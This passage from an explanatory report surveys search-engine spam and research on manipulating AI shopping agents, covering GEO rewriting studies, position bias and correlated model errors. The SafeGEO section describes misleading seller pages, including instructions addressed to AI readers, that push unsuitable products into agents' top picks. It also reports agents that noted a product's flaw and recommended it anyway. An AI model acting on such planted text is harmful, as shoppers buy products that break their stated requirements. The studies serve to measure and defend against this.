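Only 2.35% of pages in the wider collection had affiliate links, but all four engines returned such pages far more often than chance would. On average, pages with more affiliate links also ranked higher. Reviews with affiliate links used the most repetitive vocabulary of all the pages, and every page the researchers inspected that had more than 100 of these links was spam. Some careful product testers also use affiliate links, so having them doesn't make a review bad.

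Google made eleven substantial updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and affiliate links became less common in Google's results. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly became more common again. Some of the spam sites had first looked like genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, but the writing on the pages in every search engine's results had become more repetitive.

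Google's fixes worked, but it had to keep making them. In a market of buying agents, one good fix before Christmas might protect shoppers that season but do little for them the next year.

### Did smaller search engines get less spam?

Some people saw the problem as a monoculture even before Panda. In January 2011 the technology blogger Dash (2011) quoted the argument that Google "is like a monoculture", in which parasites do great damage once they have adapted to it. If people used a wider variety of search engines, the argument went, spammers would find it more expensive to fool them all.

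Bing has a small fraction of Google's users, but that didn't protect it from spam. In the study, 23% of its most frequent websites were spam, compared with 9% of Google's. DuckDuckGo did no better, but it isn't a separate test because its results were extremely similar to Bing's. The study covered three commercial brands but only two distinct sets of results. Several buying agents may likewise share one base model.

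The most likely explanation is that Bing suffered from spam aimed at Google. Every search engine can see a spam page on the open web, so a page built for Google can also appear on Bing without extra work. The timing offers some support for this. Affiliate links in Google's results dropped sharply after its updates of August and September 2022, while on Bing they kept climbing until about January 2023. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most heavily linked pages fell by almost 70%. If spammers had closed their websites because Google no longer sent them visitors, Bing's results would have improved without any action by Bing.

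But Bing may have improved its own filters that spring. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, since Microsoft reveals less about its updates than Google does. They also couldn't observe which engine a spammer was targeting. Weak filters and spillover from Google could both be factors.

ChatNoir had the least spam, although it is a plain word-matching engine. It also found fewer reviews, which is where most affiliate links are. Dividing the first row of the table by the second gives about 0.46 for ChatNoir, 0.54 for Google and 0.71 for Bing, so much of ChatNoir's lead over Google may come from returning fewer reviews. This correction is rough because some pages with affiliate links aren't reviews. The rest of the lead may come from ignoring the features that optimizers tune for Google and Bing. That protection would probably disappear if ChatNoir became popular,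 because spammers learned to fool word-matching engines in the 1990s.

This suggests that using a less popular buying agent helps only if it judges products differently from the leading one. An agent that reads the same listings and favours the same wording is exposed to spam written for the leader but lacks the leader's defences.

Those defences are expensive. Google has human reviewers, reports from users and records of an enormous number of searches, and a small search engine can't match any of these. But money can't fully explain why Google had less spam than Bing, because Bing's owner, Microsoft, is one of the richest companies in the world. Data may matter more. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European order that gives rival search engines and AI chatbots daily records of Google searches for five years at cost-based prices. The order is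 about competition, but the records could also help a smaller operator notice manipulation.

### Rules for text written to influence AI answers

Google Search now also answers questions with AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, and in a conversational form called AI Mode. Website owners have started to write for these too. Changing text so that an AI system shows, cites or recommends its subject more often is called generative engine optimization (GEO).

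On 15 May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. According to PPC Land (2026), this applied the existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. A website that breaks the rules may rank lower in Google's results or disappear from them. Southern (2026), in *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*, reported a June update that covered this kind of manipulation. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, reported an update that seemed to target mass-produced AI text.

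Google has also tightened its May 2025 advice to people who publish AI-written pages. Since 1 October 2026, it has described having a person check such pages for accuracy before they go online as "critical". Later that month, Google extended its guidance on spam posted by users to tools that let people publish generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Spammers used blog comments in much the same way in 2005, to get their links onto other people's websites.

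The search consultant Lily Ray ran 100 queries about business software and looked at companies that had published "best of" lists ranking themselves first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited such a page didn't recommend the company that wrote it. This figure doesn't show whether the lists helped, because we don't know how often Google would have recommended those companies without them. The remaining 17% could be a real gain or no gain at all. Ray also sells advice to companies that Google has penalized. She counted four Google spam updates in 2026 by early October.

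All these rules apply only to Google Search. They give Google no power over what a merchant puts in its product feed for ChatGPT, or over the text that Muse reads on a store's own pages. If Google demotes a shop for stuffing its product descriptions with keywords, an agent that goes straight to the shop will still read those descriptions.

### From ten links to one choice

A person who searches for a television sees several links and chooses among them. A study by the advertising network Chitika, cited in The Drum, found that 34% of Google's traffic went to the top result and about half as much to the second. Even when a spammer held first place, about two-thirds of visitors went elsewhere. An agent that places orders buys the product it ranks first, so first place is worth about three times as much to the seller, or more, since not every visit from a searcher led to a sale.

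Websites had to appeal to searchers as well as to the search engine. Spammers hid their keywords because a visitor who saw "cheap television" forty times would leave within a few seconds. If an agent orders without showing anyone the listing, the seller only has to persuade the agent and can leave the keywords visible.

But people's distrust of search results has limits. Bevendorff and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary users in Germany were largely unaware of SEO, and that less knowledgeable people tended to trust Google more. A buying agent could do better, since it can read all 20 results in full in the time a person takes to skim one.

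## Do different buying agents choose the same products?

A second buying agent reduces monoculture risk only if it chooses differently from the first. Researchers have mostly compared the choices of base models, which lack a finished agent's extra instructions and knowledge of the user.

### A mock store with eight products

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a simulated online store called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* It shows an AI model a page of eight products, in two rows of four, and the model picks one to buy. They copied real products from Amazon in eight categories, including fitness watches, staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. They ran 1,000 trials per category, shuffling the products' positions each time. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

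Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model with no preferences would choose each product 12.5% of the time. Some staplers never sold. No human shoppers did the same task, so we don't know whether people would have spread their purchases more widely.

To find out what drove the choices, the team also varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews at random, and added tags such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices from a fixed set. It gives each product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

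**score = position effect + tag effects − a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect**

**chance of purchase = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all eight products)**

Because the score uses the natural logarithm of price, ln, doubling the price has the same effect on a $5 product as on a $500 one. The product effect covers everything else, such as the brand and the picture. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag, which marks the store's own recommendation, added 1.06 to the score. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or 2.9, which raises a 10% chance to 24%.

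The table shows how each change affects a product's chance of being chosen, starting from 10%. The last two rows are calculated from the team's coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
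| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models responded in the same direction to every change, though often by different amounts. This is mostly good, because a sensible shopper also prefers cheap, well-rated products. But it means some tricks work on every model. A seller who buys enough fake five-star reviews to raise its rating by 0.1 gains 5 to 10 percentage points whichever model the shopper uses.

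The models differed more in their position bias, the tendency to favour a product because of where it appears on the page. All three favoured the top row, but each preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead raised that rate by only half as much. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset only a 17% increase.

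The models still showed position bias when they read a plain text list, much as an agent reads a product feed. In that format, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. This bias sends many users of one agent to the same product if a store shows everyone the same page, but spreads their purchases out if the store shuffles the products for each visitor.

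The team also tested how sellers could respond. A second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying model. It was told not to invent features. A single rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a quarter produced large gains, including 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1.

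Those large gains were rarely in the same category for different models. Toilet paper gained with Claude Sonnet 4, mousepads and office lamps with GPT-4.1, and toothpaste with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only iPhone covers gained significantly with two models. This hints that the models respond to different wording, but the team didn't test whether a description written for one model also works on another.

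### What changed in newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three. Besbes and colleagues had already found that one update reversed a model's position bias. An update like that changes what the model buys for all its users at about the same time, so a seller can suddenly lose its advantage to a rival.

Models have become better at choices with a clear right answer. When eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheapest one in 64% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. But progress wasn't steady. When one product was rated slightly higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to pick it in 7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%.

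Besbes and colleagues later ran the store with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have also replaced. The three models still chose different products and had different position biases. They also still avoided sponsored products and favoured the store's own recommendations.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The models inspected more listings than people do and were less deterred by a low rank. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. An agent's maker may therefore be able to reduce position bias by paying for more computation.

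In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the first hotel on a list only 3.7 points more often than the fifth, on average. Position barely affected most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an AI shopper chose the first option in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. When the shopper worked from images, position decided nearly every choice.

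Wadi and Ma suggest that a listing's content may now matter more than its position. If so, buying agents could become more alike as they improve, because the ACES models already agreed on which prices, ratings and reviews were better and differed most over position.

### Making the same mistakes

Two good agents will often choose the same television because it is the best one. That agreement is harmless, so evidence of a monoculture has to come from agents making the same mistakes.

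*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, it compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models agreed 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% expected by chance.

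Some pairs of models were nearly identical. Two of Meta's Llama models, one based on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer did so more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A shopper who switches agent brands could therefore end up with much the same model without knowing it.

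Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models err alike:

- **Developer:** Sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.
- **Architecture:** Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design that a model builds on, raised it by 8 points on Hugging Face. Helm lacked this information for many models.
- **Size:** Models of similar size also agreed more.
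- **Accuracy:** If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on Helm.

On Helm, two accurate models from rival companies made the same mistake more often (74%) than two average models from the same company (62%). Makers of buying agents have good reason to pick accurate base models, so their agents may be more alike than a random sample of models.

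Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, which is closer to judging listings against a shopper's request than answering exam questions is. They then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none, as if there were only five or six independent employers. Some of these applicants were probably poor candidates. Still, if one agent overlooks a product, most of the others could overlook it too.

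Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If transfer between three equally used agents were also 0.77, the effective number of targets would be about 1.2.

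The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The human figures come from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

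### Alike even when rewarded for differing

Some questions have no right answer, so agreement on them can't come from accuracy. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people for answers across 12 topics, such as any city, colour or car maker. One group only had to give a valid answer. The researchers told a second group that they would be rewarded for matching another participant, and a third for differing. People could win a real dollar, while the models were only told of a reward.

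The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| | No reward for matching or differing | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

With no reward at stake, two people gave the same answer about one time in seven. Two copies of one model gave the same answer more than half the time.

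The models correctly interpreted the third task, which rewarded copies of the same model for giving different answers. Their written reasoning was mostly about finding obscure answers, but the copies often settled on the same one. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time, while copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Models that reason step by step matched less often than the rest.

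Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the models' answers more varied. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no statistically significant effect. Giving each copy the age, job and education of a real participant brought the models closer to people, but a clear gap remained. Having a model list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random worked best, cutting agreement between copies to 12%.

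If a maker tries to protect users by telling its agent to vary its choices, copies of the agent may still choose quite similar products. Drawing at random from a list of good products would work better, although a shopper who wants the best television may not want a random one from the top ten.

### Why the models resemble each other

Spiro notes that all the major large language models train on large parts of the public internet, so they absorb the same stories and assumptions. They may also absorb people's mistakes. In Spiro's data, the topics where the models were most biased closely matched those where human forecasters had been most biased before ChatGPT appeared. But this comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

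Developers also build their models in similar ways. After a model has learned from text, they usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. If raters at different companies like the same kind of answer, the companies' models will produce more of it. Nearly all large language models also use the same basic design, the transformer. Kim and colleagues cite research that translated one model's internal representation of text into another's, which suggests that the models are similar internally as well as in their answers.

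Finally, companies may build their agents from the same components. Several agents can run on one base model, or on models derived from the same earlier model. Agents that read the same product feeds also start from the same information, whatever model they use.

Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. The features that Kim and colleagues measured explain between 34% and 61% of the variation in how similar two models' errors were, depending on the data. If shared components are the main cause, buyers could gain variety by choosing agents with unrelated base models. If the main cause is that developers all train on the same internet data, even a new model built from scratch may add little variety.

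### What counts as too much agreement?

Agents' failures are correlated when they fail together more often than they would by chance, so any measure of correlation depends on how we calculate the chance rate. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both agents always get them right, and that each agent has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice as many as before, even though neither agent's answers depend on the other's.

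Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. They took the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and added difficulty to the baseline, using a formula from educational testing:

**chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)**

Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Once the baseline accounted for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. Some pairs that had seemed strongly similar now seemed slightly less similar than would be expected by chance.

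This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these hardly seemed alike. The likeness reappeared as they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models found hard. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to detect as more of the models share the same blind spots. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

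A misleading listing may fool every agent because it is hard to judge or because the agents share a rare flaw, and the seller gains just as much either way. The most useful test is to change a listing and measure how much each agent's choices change. ACES did this for prices, ratings and tags.

### Three levels of likeness

**Copies of one agent** share every weakness of their base model and of their maker's instructions, but they don't always choose the same product. Copies of one model agreed 58% of the time in the naming experiment, and even the watch that Claude Sonnet 4 bought most often made up only 45% of its purchases. Differences in what users ask for will vary the choices further. A trick that adds 5 percentage points to a product's share can still affect all the copies by raising the odds that each one chooses that product.

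**Agents that share a base model** can differ if their makers give them different instructions. Besbes and colleagues found that telling the ACES models to ignore a product's position made little difference. When they added an instruction to put price first, the models became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. Two agents on one base model may therefore make different choices about a $40 shirt and still share a bias that neither maker intended.

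**Agents from rival developers** vary more than copies of one model, but less than people. In the naming experiment, switching from copies of one model to two different models closed about half of the gap in variety between copies and people, and about three-quarters when participants were rewarded for differing.

Using different models may reduce monoculture risk even if they all come from the same company. In the hiring simulation, employers who used various models from one company left only slightly more applicants without an interview than employers who chose from all 20 models. Employers who all used a single model left far more applicants without one. But two shopping agents from the same company may well run on the same model.

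Human shoppers share biases too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when participants chose independently, people had a stronger position bias than most of the models. A store that puts a poor product at the top of the page may therefore mislead more human shoppers than buying agents.

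## How far can a seller change an agent's choice by rewriting text?

In the ACES mock store, one AI rewrite of a product's description raised the product's share of purchases by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Other researchers have since run larger tests, including some in which the seller misleads the agent about a product that doesn't suit the shopper.

### From web pages to product listings

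*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimization, tested nine ways of rewriting web pages to make them more visible in AI-written answers. The best methods raised visibility by up to 40% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by up to 37% on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. The main measure of visibility was how many of the answer's words drew on the page, which doesn't show whether the model preferred that page to the others.

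*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kumar and Lakkaraju applied the idea to products in 2024. They used a computer search to find a string of text that made a model list a chosen product first. They tested it on ten fictitious coffee machines and promoted two of them.

### Rewriting that keeps to the facts

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger test, built from 13,746 shopping requests. The team took the requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and reworded them as messages to a shopping assistant. They average 59 words, and one asks for a solid toaster that won't ruin the toast or throw it on the floor. The team matched each request with ten Amazon listings, and human judges considered about nine of the ten relevant.

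Five models acted as the buying agent and ranked the ten listings. The researchers then chose one listing at random, had an AI model rewrite it without seeing the shopper's request, and asked for a new ranking. A move from sixth to fourth counted as a gain of two places. They measured each method on the same 2,000 requests.

The easiest method is to ask a chatbot, in one sentence, to make the listing rank higher. Of the seven chatbots tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, raising listings by an average of 0.57 and 0.56 places across the five agents. Rewrites by GPT-4o mini, a weaker chatbot, lowered listings by 0.36 places.

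The team turned common advice about writing for AI into fifteen sets of instructions, such as sounding authoritative or adding answers to common questions, and gave them to GPT-4.1. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request had done with the same model. Advertising copy moved products down by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the agent, and an authoritative tone moved them down by 1.4 places with GPT-5. Some of the language that sellers use to impress people apparently hurts their products' ranking with these agents.

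The team then automated the search for better instructions. GPT-4.1 rewrote a batch of 100 listings, four models ranked the results, and GPT-4.1 read the scores and revised the instructions. This process ran for 20 batches from each of the fifteen starting points. The team left out GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 so it could test the instructions on unfamiliar agents. The optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations of instructions and agent.

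The table gives the places gained with each agent. The averages are calculated from the team's figures.

| Agent's model | One sentence, GPT-5 rewrites | One sentence, GPT-4.1 rewrites | Common advice, average | Optimized, average | Optimized, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (unfamiliar) | +0.41 | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (unfamiliar) | +0.65 | −0.22 | −1.05 | −0.14 | +0.40 |
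| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.13 | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.87 | −0.05 | −0.72 | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.72 | +0.44 | −0.34 | +0.37 | +0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from repairing bad instructions. The largest gains, about four places, came from fixing instructions that had told GPT-4.1 to replace the description with a short story, which the team had included because it expected them to fail. The final results on the strongest models stayed near zero, ranging from −0.50 to +0.11 places with GPT-5 and from −0.64 to +0.40 with Claude. On average, the optimized instructions did about as well as one sentence given to the same rewriter.

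A seller may still be able to change an agent's choice by rewriting text. With four of the five agents, GPT-5 with a one-sentence instruction beat GPT-4.1 with its best optimized instructions, so a seller who optimized the instructions for a stronger rewriter might gain more.

### Fifteen starting points, one pattern

The fifteen original sets of instructions had little in common except a requirement to keep to the facts, but after optimization they closely resembled each other. Most now required words shoppers are likely to use, clearly labelled sections, typical uses of the product and no unsupported claims. The new versions did better than the originals in all fifteen cases with GPT-5 and in thirteen with Claude, although the optimizer did not use either model's rankings.

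A seller may therefore not need a different style for every agent. But GPT-4.1 made all the revisions, so the fifteen versions may have converged partly because of its writing tendencies. GPT-5's rewrites ranked far higher than GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-5 shortened listings by about 14 words on average and GPT-4.1 lengthened them by about 170, so the higher rankings did not come from added length.

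Much of this rewriting is useful to shoppers. In one example, a hospital worker wanted shoes and insoles, and GPT-4.1 added nurses to an insole listing as possible buyers. It also added that the insoles reduce the impact on knees and the lower back, though the original promised only shock absorption and cushioning. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one optimized set of instructions with the original listings and scored their faithfulness at 91 out of 100. They didn't check the rewrites from the one-sentence request, which didn't tell the chatbot to be truthful.

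### Rewriting that misleads

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the seller of an unsuitable product rewrites the product's page. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests with firm requirements, for six kinds of product including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. One request, for example, was for headphones with at least 30 hours of battery life. ChatGPT's shopping research tool found about 20 candidate products for each request, along with web pages about them.

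The researchers picked three poor candidates per request as targets. By their labels, 97% of the targets broke at least one of the shopper's requirements, and the rest were worse than other options. For each trial, they rewrote one of the 22 pages the agent saw, supposedly the target seller's own, and left the others truthful.

They tried 22 kinds of rewriting, which work in three broad ways:

- **Changing the content:** claiming that the product meets a requirement when it doesn't, leaving out a limitation, or surrounding it with irrelevant praise.
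- **Making claims look better supported:** presenting the seller's page as independent, or adding language that sounds like evidence.
- **Addressing the model:** making the product stand out to an AI reader, or including instructions for it.

Eight of the 22 combine these into pages that a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a truthful page that used the same format and mentioned the product's limitation.

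The table shows how often the target reached the agent's top three. Every row except the first is an average over the eight plausible kinds of page, and the last five rows each add one defence.

| Page and defence | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful page | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| Misleading page, no added defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% | 72.6% |
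| Ignore instructions found in pages | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 72.5% |
| Weigh all the pages evenly | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 62.9% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
| Check claims before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 46.8% |

Across all 22 kinds of rewriting, every model's rate without a defence was lower, ranging from 56% for Gemma to 86% for Devstral. The target's chances were almost the same with the truthful page as with the original, so the format alone didn't cause the effect.

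An agent that places orders would have done more harm than one that only recommends. Gemma's first choice broke a requirement in 76% of trials with a misleading page, up from 17% with the truthful page. But its top three still included at least one product the researchers had marked as a right answer in 68% of trials, down from 71%. A shopper who compared all three could often have found a good product, while an agent that ordered the first would usually have bought an unsuitable one. For DeepSeek, the share of shortlists with a right answer fell more, from 68% to 58%.

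In one trial, Gemma ranked a pair of headphones 15th after reading the truthful page, and noted that the battery lasted less than the required 30 hours. When the page looked like an independent buying guide, Gemma ranked the same headphones first and didn't mention the battery requirement. In another trial, it correctly noted that a page about an office chair came from the seller, but still ranked the chair first, even though it was over the shopper's budget.

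Gemma ranked the target product in its top three in 93% of the cases where it missed the flaw, and still did so in 59% of the cases where it recognized the flaw. DeepSeek also often cited the evidence against a product and then recommended it anyway.

The amount of other material also mattered. When DeepSeek read only five pages instead of 22, the target reached the top three 99% of the time. This may be partly because fewer rivals then had any evidence in their favour. Even so, an agent that saves money by reading very little could be much easier to mislead.

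GPT-5.5 produced most of the labels, and some are debatable. Two people checked 60 requests and agreed with GPT-5.5 75% to 79% of the time on whether a product met a requirement, about as often as they agreed with each other. The rates at which agents broke requirements are therefore approximate. The jump in the target's ranking doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing the same product before and after the rewrite.

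### Making the agent check

The best defence required the agent to list the important claims about each product, look for evidence for and against them in all the pages, and only then rank the products. The target still reached the top three in 39% to 73% of trials, far more often than with a truthful page. The checks also made some models less accurate. DeepSeek's top three contained a right answer 51% of the time with the checks and 58% without them.

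Telling the agent to ignore instructions in the pages had little effect, because most of the misleading pages contained none. Asking for reasons and citations made two of the four models slightly easier to mislead. A misleading page contains plenty of reasons, and the agent can cite it accurately without checking whether it is true.

### Do gains come from better content or from deception?

Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with a simple defence, products rise because their listings have improved, whereas Wen and colleagues find that unsuitable products rise because their sellers mislead the agent. Several differences between the tests explain most of this apparent conflict.

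Bagga and colleagues tested fourteen manipulative writing styles on 200 listings. Their ranking instructions told each agent to push down listings with clearly misleading claims and to report any questionable ones. GPT-5 reported every listing full of extreme superlatives, and those products fell about four places.

The team also had GPT-4.1 search for manipulative instructions that gained places without being reported. The instructions shifted towards sober, factual prose, and the ones that began with superlatives ended up gaining half a place with GPT-5. This is the main evidence that the agents rewarded better content.

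The choice of model explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Listings with invented statistics dropped 3.3 places with GPT-5, 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.2 with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose 1.7 with DeepSeek V3.2 and about as much with Llama 4 Maverick. Wen and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model as the agent, and they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Both studies found that invented evidence can work on DeepSeek's models.

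The products also differed. A listing picked at random from ten relevant ones is usually a reasonable choice, so a truthful rewrite has little to correct and a false claim may add little. Wen's targets were mostly products that an agent should have rejected, and the misleading page hid the fact that ruled them out.

Wen's rewriter also received the requirement that the product failed, while Bagga's didn't receive the shopper's request. A real seller probably has less information than Wen's rewriter and more than Bagga's. It can't read each request, but a headphone seller knows that shoppers ask about battery life.

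Differences in the standard defences probably matter less. Wen's agents also had instructions to distrust vague marketing and ignore commands in the pages, but still failed. A warning about misleading claims works best against text that looks misleading. In Bagga's test the agent had only the listings, so it had no independent way to catch a calm, specific lie about a battery. The volunteers who checked for accuracy read ordinary rewrites, not those from the search for undetected manipulation, so the latter may contain false claims.

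Both teams' results fit a simpler explanation, that truthful rewriting affects an agent's choices slightly and deception can affect them greatly if the agent's model doesn't recognize it. No one has tested how well the leading commercial models would resist Wen's more plausible pages.

### Equal products on live web pages

Newer agents can still be sensitive to wording. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One version kept its original text, and the researchers rewrote each of the other five with a different GEO method. They gave the six addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok, and asked for a ranking.

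If wording had no effect, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version written by a method called CORE came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. CORE repeatedly revises its text based on the rankings it gets, including some from ChatGPT itself. It beat four other methods, including the one from Bagga and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually put CORE's version last and chose the original most often.

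These gains are much larger than those from Bagga's optimized instructions, probably because the six products were otherwise the same, so the wording didn't have to outweigh any real difference in quality. In a market with many nearly identical products, such as phone cables or plain T-shirts, a seller would gain a great deal from this kind of rewriting, while a shopper would lose almost nothing by getting one version instead of another. The experiment doesn't show whether CORE could lift a poor product above a good one.

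Kong and colleagues also checked 400 rewritten descriptions and found numbers that the specifications didn't support in 86 of them, but 80 of those came from a method that deliberately adds statistics. CORE's success therefore mostly didn't depend on made-up numbers, although the check didn't cover other kinds of claim. Page order still affected the results. With equal prices, CORE came first for 74% of brands on ChatGPT in one order and 94% in the reverse order.

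### When every seller rewrites

Bagga's and Wen's teams changed one seller's text and left its rivals' text alone. In a real market, the rivals would copy anything that worked. Puerto and colleagues tested this situation by letting between one and ten sellers use the same method on a list of ten products. They used only methods that improve or rephrase a seller's own text, with no hidden instructions or attacks on rivals.

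Most of the methods gave no statistically significant gain, even for a single seller. The team tried nine methods in six areas, which were three product categories (general retail, video games and books) and three sets of questions about other subjects. With GPT-4o mini, only three of the 54 combinations gave a significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method in retail was putting a short summary for AI readers at the top of the description, which raised products by an average of 0.36 places. It left 61% of the products where they were and moved 13% down.

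For the two best methods, the average gain per seller shrank as more sellers joined in, and it approached zero when all ten did, because one product can rise only if another falls. The same limit applies to current agents, but the size of the gains may differ because both models tested are old.

Sellers may keep paying for rewriting even when it no longer gains them anything on average. Suppose nine of ten sellers have adopted a method and each has gained 0.04 places in the ranking. The tenth seller has then lost 0.36 places and can recover them only by adopting the method too. Once all ten have adopted it, the ranking may look much as it did at the start, but every seller is now paying for rewriting.

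The first seller to find a new trick still profits until rivals copy it. Puerto and colleagues point out that this rewards a constant search for new methods. In the earlier example, where a trick takes 73 days to pay for itself, rivals who copied it within a month could make it unprofitable. Rivals can easily copy a trick that is visible in a public listing, but it is harder to copy one in a product feed that only OpenAI can read.

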